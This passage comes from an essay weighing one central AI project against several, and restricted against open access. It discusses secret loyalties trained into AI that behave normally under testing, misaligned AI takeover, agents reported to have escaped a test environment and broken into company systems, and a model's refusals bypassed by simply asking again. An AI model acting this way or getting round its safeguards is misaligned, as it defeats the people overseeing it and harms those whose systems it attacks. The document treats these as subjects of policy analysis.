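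The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips, it might build a longer lead and be able to pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American one. A government that had set up the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop at the crucial moment.

Another argument for centralisation adapts Bostrom's urn. Each project draws from an urn of possible AIs, and one bad draw could be fatal. Suppose each project has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* projects get through a year safely is 0.99^*n*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is 4.9 per cent for five projects and 39.5 per cent for 50. Five projects running for ten years face the same risk as 50 running for one.

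The risk from having several projects depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. AI companies use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so the same hidden flaw could appear in all their models. The table shows the yearly risk of catastrophe under different assumptions.

| Assumption | 1 project | 5 projects | 50 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% each, fully independent | 1.0% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
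| Half the risk from a flaw that all share | 1.0% | 3.0% | 22.6% |
| All the risk from a shared flaw | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Three in a million each, fully independent | 0.0003% | 0.0015% | 0.015% |

The bottom row uses a risk of three in a million, which the physicist Arthur Compton set as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, as some scientists feared. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want AI developers to stay near that threshold. If they could, the number of developers would hardly matter. The argument for fewer projects is therefore strongest for people who think each project is quite dangerous.

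The number of projects may also change how dangerous each one is. If competition doubled each project's yearly risk to 2 per cent, five projects would carry a combined risk of 9.6 per cent. But a project with no rival might become careless, because nobody outside would have the expertise to expose its mistakes. It might also attempt more, as Forethought's international project would by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get far enough ahead to slow down later. A single project is safer than five projects at 1 per cent each only if its own yearly risk is below 4.9 per cent.

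A Western merger would still leave more than one project in the world. If five Western developers and one Chinese developer each carried an independent 1 per cent risk, merging the Western five would cut the combined risk from 5.9 to 2.0 per cent.

The calculation also leaves out successes. If each of five projects had an independent 40 per cent chance of discovering how to make AI reliably safe, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 92 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a single project. But one company's discovery helps only if the others adopt it or if that company's safe AI can protect people from the others' unsafe AI. Neither is certain, because companies guard valuable methods and attack may prove easier than defence.

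### One perimeter or several

Security is Belfield's best argument against leaving development to private companies. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of protection for model weights, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the intelligence service of a major state. Reaching the highest levels might mean vetting employees' finances and sex lives, requiring permission for foreign travel and making people work in cramped, windowless rooms. Few companies would do that voluntarily while their competitors did not. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* reports that RAND also found that keeping weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help.

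Hadshar and Davidson reply that a government could give that help to several companies, or make it compulsory. Their critics answer that overall security would then be only as good as the weakest company's. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a central project, but only a one-in-three chance against each of three separate companies. If the attempts are independent, it has a 70 per cent chance of stealing at least one model. To match the central project, each company would have to cut its own risk of theft to about 21 per cent. The comparison slightly overstates the companies' disadvantage, because the worst-protected one may not have the best model.

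A central project would also attract more determined thieves, and attract them sooner. Some security weaknesses multiply as a project adds people and buildings, so a very large project might have more of them than several small ones. Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project despite its wartime secrecy and enormous resources. Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation would probably do more to keep model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them.

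### What the people in charge could do

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad", though they stress that they are very uncertain. Their deciding concern is concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any one of several projects would, no competitor able to reveal its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the government, partly because there is only one president to deal with it.

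Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group could exploit such a position in *AI-enabled coups*. They identify three routes:

1. Leaders replace people with AI that obeys only them. Past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many failed when those people refused. An army or civil service run by obedient AI would remove that obstacle.
2. Somebody gives AI systems a secret loyalty during training. The systems behave normally in tests and in ordinary use, but favour that person when it matters. If governments then put them in charge of weapons or important offices, the conspirator controls those too.
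3. A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers while everyone else has only weaker AI.

None of these routes requires a single project. The head of a private company might take the second or third, and fierce competition could make that easier by giving executives an excuse to skip internal checks. But a central project makes exclusive access easier to keep and leaves fewer independent experts who could discover a secret loyalty. In a national project, the person best placed to take the first route may already command the army.

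The original Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for democratic control. Belfield recounts that the government hid the project's funding from Congress, the vice-president and the cabinet, and that there was no public debate on whether to build, test or use the bomb. He expects an allied partnership to do better because foreign governments and investors would demand information before contributing. Some readers of Schneier and Sanders's essay also worried about democratic control under public ownership, and doubted that the present US administration would run AI for the public good.

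### Whether a national project would provoke an attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing undermines itself. Its supporters assume that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps by making other countries' nuclear weapons useless. They also assume that governments understand this and put survival first. If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres or chip factories before it finished.

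Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If foreign spies can steal the project's results, rivals keep pace and the United States gains little, but if they can't, rivals have more reason to use force. Extreme security also tends to gather the work in one place, which makes it a better target. China might hold back from attacking if it thought it was winning, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

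Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reaches a similar conclusion with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They imagine the American project as a desert compound full of chips and researchers, easily visible to satellites. A rival could bribe its staff, quietly corrupt its training runs or hack its cooling system, and could fire missiles if those methods failed. Putting the compound underground might make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They argue that any country that tries to dominate through AI can expect others to sabotage the attempt, and they call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

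They oppose a monopoly and want several great powers to keep their own AI, but they also want governments to track advanced chips, protect model weights and keep dangerous systems from terrorists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on Katzke and Futerman, adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

This argument has a gap, because a rival that fears superintelligence should also fear it in a company's hands, especially if it expects the government to take over a successful company. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe the largest private efforts as AI Manhattan Projects that are already under way. An official national project would still look more threatening, because it would have a declared purpose and military planners in charge. The danger of provoking rivals is therefore a stronger reason to avoid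 any bid for dominance, public or private, than to prefer five companies to one agency.

Katzke and Futerman propose an international agreement. They model the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative scores, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected score is 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above 1/9.

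That is a very low bar, and it depends on valuing racing alone at 2. A government that expected to win safely might value it at 9, and should then hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The game therefore shows what governments would have to believe about the dangers for an agreement to hold, but governments disagree about those dangers. Belfield's partnership might help with trust, since a secret first strike would be hard to plan with so many participants, and the partners could show China edited safety results.

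### Takeover by AI or takeover by people

Many supporters of centralisation accept that it would concentrate power, but think an AI that escapes human control is the greater danger. Hadshar and Davidson say this is one way their own view could be wrong. They put the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many researchers do, and haven't modelled the trade-off between the two risks.

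Invented figures show how much depends on that estimate. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of takeover by AI by a quarter but double the risk of takeover by people from 3 to 6 per cent. For someone who puts the initial risk from AI at 8 per cent, the project would remove 2 percentage points of risk and add 3, so they should oppose it if the two outcomes are equally bad. For someone who starts at 40 per cent, it would remove 10 points and add the same 3, so they should support it. The case for the project is stronger if a permanent dictatorship is less bad than extinction.

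The two risks are partly connected, though. A participant in the discussion under *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone using AI to seize a country would have to trust it with enormous power, and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. A misaligned system would then have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. A project that made a human coup easier might therefore lose some of the safety it had gained.

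### Safeguards for a central project

The proposed safeguards try to divide authority over the project, give outsiders access to its models and settle in advance whom those models serve.

Forethought's plan for an international project has the most detailed division of authority. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Releasing model weights, deploying a model or changing its basic aims would take two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these decisions alone, but to reach two thirds of the votes it would need nearly all of the other founders' 15 per cent or some votes from countries that joined later.

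Physical measures would back up the votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If engineers could make it work, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

This would make it harder for one government to seize the project openly, particularly before a model was in use. It is a less convincing safeguard afterwards, because the project has to decrypt a model somewhere to run it, and the country hosting that data centre might copy the weights or disconnect the switch. The other founders would have to notice in time and be willing to act against an ally with a superior AI. The votes also wouldn't stop a majority from excluding everybody else.

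Outside access to the project's models would reduce its lead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central body that only does the initial training and safety tests, and must then let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. If there are several projects, they suggest requiring the leading developer to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Customers and competitors would then have capable AI of their own if the leader abused its position. But sharing weights with more companies gives thieves more places to steal them from, which weakens some of the security that justified centralisation.

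The most direct safeguard against a coup is to set rules on whom the AI serves. Developers could train it to refuse to help anyone, including the head of the project, seize power illegally, and let outside auditors check it for secret loyalties. Katzke and Futerman compare this to wanting soldiers who refuse illegal orders. But the people who train a model can also retrain it, so the safeguard depends on outsiders being able to check every new version. Auditors can't yet be sure of finding a well-hidden loyalty, and a central project could stop admitting them.

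Hadshar and Davidson asked what would make a project respect any of these limits once it was powerful enough to ignore them, and found no plan that seemed close to strong enough. A monopoly that stopped sharing access would be breaking a policy, but it would not lose customers to rivals, as an ordinary company does when it stops selling good products. A project that began with divided control and regular audits would still be much less dangerous than one without them, because conspirators would have to defeat these checks before the project became powerful enough to ignore them.

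One proposal aims to get some of the benefits of centralisation without a monopoly. Several companies could continue to build frontier AI, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. The body could slow all of them together, and each company would still have competitors able to expose its misconduct. Some supporters of centralisation reply that giving a body the power to decide who trains what is already a form of central control. That is true, and its officials could abuse that power, for instance by favouring one company, but they wouldn't have their own superintelligence to help them do it.

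## The case for wide access and stronger defences

Licences, approvals and central projects are meant to keep dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it. Some writers expect that effort to fail eventually and think it would make society less safe in the meantime. They would let many people have powerful AI and work on defences that protect against any attacker. They accept that AI can do serious harm, and their argument doesn't depend on doubting the sincerity of people who want restrictions.

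### Why restricted access could be dangerous

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, made an early version of the case in reply to Anderljung and colleagues. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, considered two futures. If AI turns out to be merely useful, liability law can deal with it and licensing achieves little. If it becomes the most powerful technology ever made, he argued, licensing is dangerous:

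1. Nobody can build a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, any more than they could build such a computer or pen.
2. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service, such as a chatbot.
3. The few people with full access can retrain the model, study its workings and use it to build better ones, so their advantage grows.
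4. Anyone who craves power now has a strong reason to steal a copy, train their own, or get a job at one of the companies or on the licensing board.
5. Everyone else has to face these people with much weaker tools.

Parts of this argument have aged badly. Howard put the cost of a leading model at about $100 million, which thousands of companies could have paid, but the full cost is now billions of dollars. He thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that gave transformative AI less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. He also argued that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But in the summer of 2026, models reached real systems while their developers were still testing them. If testing counts as use, rules on use have to apply inside the laboratory too.

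The higher cost makes his main worry more pressing, though, because fewer organisations can now build a frontier model of their own.

### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the position more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They contrast non-proliferation, which limits how many actors hold a dangerous capability, with resilience, which uses defences to withstand misuse without preventing access.

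Some supporters of wide access would put the main defences outside the model because a model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful uses from legitimate ones. For example, a criminal trying to steal an employee's password may use AI to search social media for personal details and then write a persuasive email. A marketing department might use AI for the same tasks. Email filters and browser warnings can catch the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message, without stopping anyone from writing emails.

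Their other objection to non-proliferation is that it depends on a single barrier. If someone steals the weights or finds a much cheaper way to train a model, a society that relied on the barrier has little else to protect it. With few developers, many products also rely on the same model, so one flaw can expose them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a precedent in cybersecurity. In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited more because they had better access to their own systems. The internet's early years were still painful, and 15-year-olds knocked out major shopping sites. Narayanan and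 Kapoor expect a rough transition this time too, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids.

They also expect AI to change the economy slowly, over decades, but their case for resilience doesn't depend on that. They acknowledge that an attacker can use AI without waiting for a large organisation to change how it works.

### Defensive acceleration and a research commons

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that favour defence. He calls his programme d/acc, which according to Big Think stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Indoor air filters that remove viruses are a good example, because they work against a natural outbreak, a laboratory leak or a weapon without anyone being watched. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, also reported progress on open-source vaccines that outsiders can verify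 and on Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts.

Buterin also has a political reason for favouring defence. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he suggests that island powers tended to become free and open because they were easy to defend, while conquest was the better strategy on the Mongolian steppe. This is a rough generalisation (Japan was an island that shut out most foreigners for two centuries), but it is plausible that people who can protect themselves have less need of a strong ruler.

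Filters and vaccines don't give outsiders any influence over AI itself. In July 2026, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposed a way to give them some in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He had been troubled by an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. He objected that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism.

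He wants a research commons in which universities, companies and public bodies share frontier-scale computing power, the best models and expert staff. Researchers could then work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He compares this to the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open to all. He thinks the commons would also improve safety, because medicine and aviation became safer when many people could find and correct mistakes. Unlike Howard, he explicitly rejects the idea of openness whatever the consequences.

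### The marginal-risk test

An open-weight model can help a criminal, but so can a search engine, so the marginal-risk test counts only what the model adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues divided it into six steps:

1. Specify the threat: who would attack, whom, and how.
2. Establish how serious the threat is without open models.
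3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

A criminal can turn a published security fix into an attack on people who haven't yet installed it, because comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw. Specialists have exploited this for years, but their skills were scarce, and automatic updates protect many users within days.

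AI removes much of the scarcity. Anthropic gave its closed model, Mythos Preview, 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from 8 of them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has since built working attacks for six Firefox releases at about $1,000 each. It used fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. A closed model's developer can at least monitor for such use and ban the user. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task when the AI Security Institute tested it, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

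The added risk is therefore real. A browser maker can reduce it by sending fixes to users sooner after publishing them, but a hospital that can't easily restart its machines will find that harder. The main uncertainty is how many criminals will try, and how many of them would have succeeded with a closed model anyway.

In biology, a novice who tries to build a known virus can already find most of the instructions online, but still faces defences such as controls on dangerous materials and screening of DNA orders. The laboratory trial from mid-2025 used closed models without their safety classifiers, which are roughly equivalent to an open model with its safeguards removed. Its result suggests that the added risk was small at the time, but the trial was too small and is now too old to give much confidence about today's models.

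Defenders could expand the screening of DNA orders fairly quickly, but a new vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute. The uncertainty also matters more than in the Firefox case because a mistake could start a pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. That is true only if AI adds no more to the risk than the internet did, which the test is meant to measure.

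The test can miss cumulative change when regulators apply it to one release at a time. Suppose each new open model makes an attack 20 per cent cheaper than the last. Each release adds little to what was already available, but after ten the attack costs about 11 per cent of its original price. To catch this, a regulator would have to compare each model with those available on a fixed starting date as well as with the model before it.

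### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why dangerous capabilities tend to spread. The best model costs more each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, and a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin by monitoring enrichment plants and end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

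She therefore wants governments to use the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

The lag between closed and open models is the best available measure of how long defenders have to prepare. The US government's testing body, CAISI, compared Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 with closed models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measured the lag with an index of general ability.

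| Source | Date (2026) | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Some of these figures may understate the open models' lag. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. The lag may also be longer for the most dangerous skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July the open model Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in 41 hacking tasks. The best closed models, without safeguards, achieved it about 20 times on average.

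If the October figure held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, an open model with the same hacking skill would appear in May or June 2027. Some defensive work could be done by then. Software makers could use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in widely used programs. Governments could pay for simulated attacks on hospitals and power companies, like those that technology companies already commission. They could also offer rewards for finding flaws in software that no technology company maintains, and rehearse recovery from a major attack. In biology, they could extend the screening of DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. But replacing a hospital's old computers could easily take more than seven months, and developing a universal flu vaccine, as Toner suggests, would take longer than that too.

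Such projects need more lead time. Better forecasts would help defenders start earlier, and developers could delay releasing the most capable open models. Z.ai, for example, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks.

### When attack is cheaper than defence

A defender has to guard every way in because an attacker needs only one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open releases, Papadatos, who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The attacks are also becoming very cheap. The AI Security Institute calculated that, at list prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper model didn't get as far.

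Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, replies that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. When agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into his company's systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

His reply works well for software that updates itself, because one fix protects everybody who receives it. It works less well for hospitals with old machines, and even less well for biology, where each person has to be protected separately. There might be no defence against a weapon as easy to make as Bostrom's imaginary bomb of glass and metal. Supporters of wide access would then have to control the materials or, if the materials were everywhere, withhold the knowledge for as long as possible.

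### Weights that nobody can recall

When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, a company has good reason to wait before releasing it openly, because it can still publish the model later but can't take it back once it has.

Supporters reply that thieves can steal closed weights, and that a society with no other defences would then be in serious trouble. That is a reason to build the defences, but risking theft is still better than releasing the weights. Howard makes a stronger argument that concentrated power may be irreversible too. He compares licensing to leaded petrol, which survived for decades because it was profitable. Delaying release by a few months, with a fixed end date, would avoid most of this problem because it would leave time to prepare without creating a permanent elite.

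### Dependence on computing power

Anyone can download a large open model, but running it at full size takes expensive chips, and training a rival takes far more of them. Releasing the weights doesn't change who owns those chips. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons would have less to spend than the largest private laboratories, though he hopes that having less would lead its researchers to ideas the laboratories overlook.

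Open weights still shift some power. A user who dislikes one cloud provider can run the same model with another, and the developer cannot alter it or switch it off. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. People without a data centre can therefore run capable AI, but later than everyone else. The supply of new open models also depends on companies such as Z.ai continuing to give them away.

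### If AI escapes human control

Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI that escapes human control, because societies have long experience of criminals with new tools but none of machines cleverer than people. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more hopeful, but its argument depends on the leading companies learning to make their own AI safe, which nobody yet knows how to do. If they succeed, it argues, their lead of about six months would give them time to warn everybody and prepare for dangerous open models.

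Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of catastrophe speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They admit that encouraging open models would make a superintelligence harder to contain. They advise governments to encourage such models cautiously and be ready to change course.

### Which rules supporters accept

These writers resist rules on who may build or possess a general-purpose model, but none of them opposes regulation as such. Howard supports special rules for high-risk uses, such as medicine, and wants anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to report serious incidents, and they praise regulators of driverless cars for being willing to revoke a company's licence.

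In their follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor resist some restrictions more than others. They demand more justification for a measure if it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild, and think it could help by giving defenders time to prepare. Toner accepts more restriction than they do, including keeping the newest models private for months or even years.

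They also admit that resilience needs legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to work together, which the US government has been bad at arranging, and that restricting a few companies is much easier. They expect pressure for harsher controls if governments neglect the defences, and open models will keep improving in the meantime.

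## The charge that warnings about AI are a bid for control

Narayanan, Kapoor and Toner argue against restrictions without questioning the motives of the people who propose them. Other critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their own products, either to impress customers or to get rules that keep competitors out. Since 2025 the main targets have been Anthropic and Amodei. Most of the prominent accusers have commercial interests of their own.

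### Baptists, bootleggers and cartels

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known version of the charge in June 2023, three weeks after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) borrowed from economics the idea that two kinds of people support a ban. "Baptists" sincerely want to prevent harm, as devout Christians did when they campaigned against alcohol, while "bootleggers" want to profit from the ban, as gangsters did by selling illegal drink. Andreessen thought some people who warned about AI were Baptists, but the chief executives were bootleggers who wanted protection from start-ups and open-source software.

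Andreessen expected the bootleggers to win. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and said it had left the same banks much larger. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*, reports that Andreessen told a podcast in July that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel". His firm wouldn't say which companies he meant. The firm had its own interest, since it invests in technology start-ups, and Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which was giving its models away.

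Andreessen also suspected the motives of some of the Baptists because, he said, universities and campaign groups paid them to attack AI. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs followed one of the links offered as evidence and found a Stanford project that had identified many benefits of AI as well as some dangers.

Andreessen accepted that attacking people's motives wasn't enough, so he also argued that the danger wasn't real. He wrote that software isn't alive, so it has no goals and can't decide to kill anybody. He also complained that people who believed in the danger never said how anyone would know that AI was becoming dangerous. Both arguments are weaker now. AI agents aren't alive, but they have taken unauthorised action against real organisations, and OpenAI's safety framework specifies in advance which hacking abilities would make a model "Critical".

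Conservative columnists revived the charge in 2026. In the Washington Examiner in July, Eric Miller, a Washington adviser on technology and regulation, quoted Amodei's June essay, which said AI might soon look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials" than like aeroplanes and cars. Miller thought the resulting rules would suit Anthropic very well, because a ten-person start-up couldn't afford the tests or the compliance staff. He approvingly cited a French technologist's summary of Amodei's position, "please, dear legislators, ban my competition".

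Erick Erickson went further in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, September 2026). Amodei had just proposed that the leading companies slow down together, and had written that antitrust law made it helpful for the government to mediate. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, replied that the companies should stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Erickson agreed, and noted that Amodei had asked for audits but not for product liability. A large company can easily afford an audit, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does.

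An agreement between rivals to slow down does resemble a cartel. A secret cartel would not normally invite the government to take part openly, but the government-protected kind that Andreessen described might. Whether the agreement would harm the public depends on how dangerous AI is, which Erickson hardly discusses. His point about liability is better, although liability alone works badly when a disaster costs more than the company owns.

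In July, Amodei acknowledged on Anthropic's website that people had accused the company of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. He replied that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

### Huang's complaint

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, criticized Amodei at the VivaTech trade show in Paris in June 2025. According to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, Huang was asked about job losses and said that Amodei thinks AI is "so scary that only they should do it". He added that safe development happens in the open, not "in a dark room".

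Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed that only his company could build safe AI. He had asked for a national transparency standard, which would also apply to Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes Amodei's own reply, in a podcast at the end of July. He called the claim that he wanted to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He also objected to the label "doomer". His father had died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to about 95 per cent within the next few years, so Amodei had a personal reason to want science to move faster. He called the view that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense". Nvidia accused him in turn of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source".

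The two men clashed again over China. In January 2026 Amodei told the World Economic Forum in Davos that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this in April, Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Patel tried enriched uranium instead, and Huang called that "a lousy analogy". Huang was open about his commercial reason for disliking the comparison, though that reason doesn't settle whether he is right about it. He said that giving up the Chinese market would damage the American chip industry "all for the benefit of one company". NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy* reports that Huang had lobbied intensely for permission to sell Nvidia's H-200 chips in China, and that the Trump administration had agreed in return for 25 per cent of the sales.

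Huang didn't deny every danger. Asked about the possibility of a Chinese company finding the flaws in American software first, he told Patel, "It's not good. So let's not let it happen." But in a July 2026 interview with Axios, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" and said some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". Nvidia supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he was criticising his own customers.

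### Altman and the bomb shelter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, and offered the model only to selected organisations. On the *Core Memory* podcast, Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared it to a company building a bomb and then selling a bomb shelter for $100 million, only to customers it has picked. He said some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, though he granted that there would be "legitimate safety concerns".

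OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for business customers, and both were preparing to go public. Earlier that month OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, quotes a reply from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Brundage said this was not Anthropic's story, and that OpenAI's leaders should stop caricaturing a rival when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

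The bomb comparison also leaves out that Mythos Preview found flaws that already existed, and that fixing them helps people who have never paid Anthropic. Google and Microsoft were among those with early access, and when they repair a browser or an operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits. But an organisation that wanted Mythos to search its own private systems needed Anthropic to choose it, and Altman could fairly object to that.

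### The exchange of August 2026

The fullest argument between the two sides began on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks called this hubris and repeated his accusation, which dates from at least October 2025, that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules only it could easily follow. Sacks has interests too. His firm was an early investor in Palantir and SpaceX, according to PYMNTS, and Palantir signed the July letter defending open models.

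Anthropic's head of communications called the alleged prediction "complete and utter nonsense", and another employee, Sholto Douglas, said it was completely false. Webull reports that Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight, but said the larger problem was that serious people had believed it. Sacks pointed out that Amodei hadn't addressed the quotation himself. The evidence for the quotation is hearsay, and Baker, who repeated it, has partly withdrawn it.

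In a long post on 15 August, Amodei answered the charge about regulation. He rejected the choice between giving AI to a few companies and politicians and distributing it widely, because fair institutions can spread power too. Courts may feel stuffy and elitist, he wrote, but they protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. He then gave examples of rules that burden the leaders more than their challengers:

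- California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a lower threshold, to which Anthropic objected.
- Anthropic wants stricter tests for frontier models than for models behind the frontier.
- The limits on pace that it prefers would slow the best models and leave those catching up alone.

Amodei conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the cost of computing, not regulation, and thought open models only a partial remedy.

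Sacks replied that any agency would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for long queues, and that China would not accept such delays. In his summary, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he and his allies think it "too powerful to centralize". Kahn answered that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

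The exemptions are a good answer to Miller, whose ten-person start-up wouldn't have to comply with SB 53, but a weaker one to Erickson. He thinks the competitor with most to lose is Meta, which is far too big for an exemption, and a successful newcomer would come under the rules at about the time it began to threaten Anthropic. Amodei also told his August readers that slowing the frontier would hurt the leading companies' business interests, which is hard to reconcile with his September description of his plan as one that wouldn't lose them any commercial advantage.

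### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

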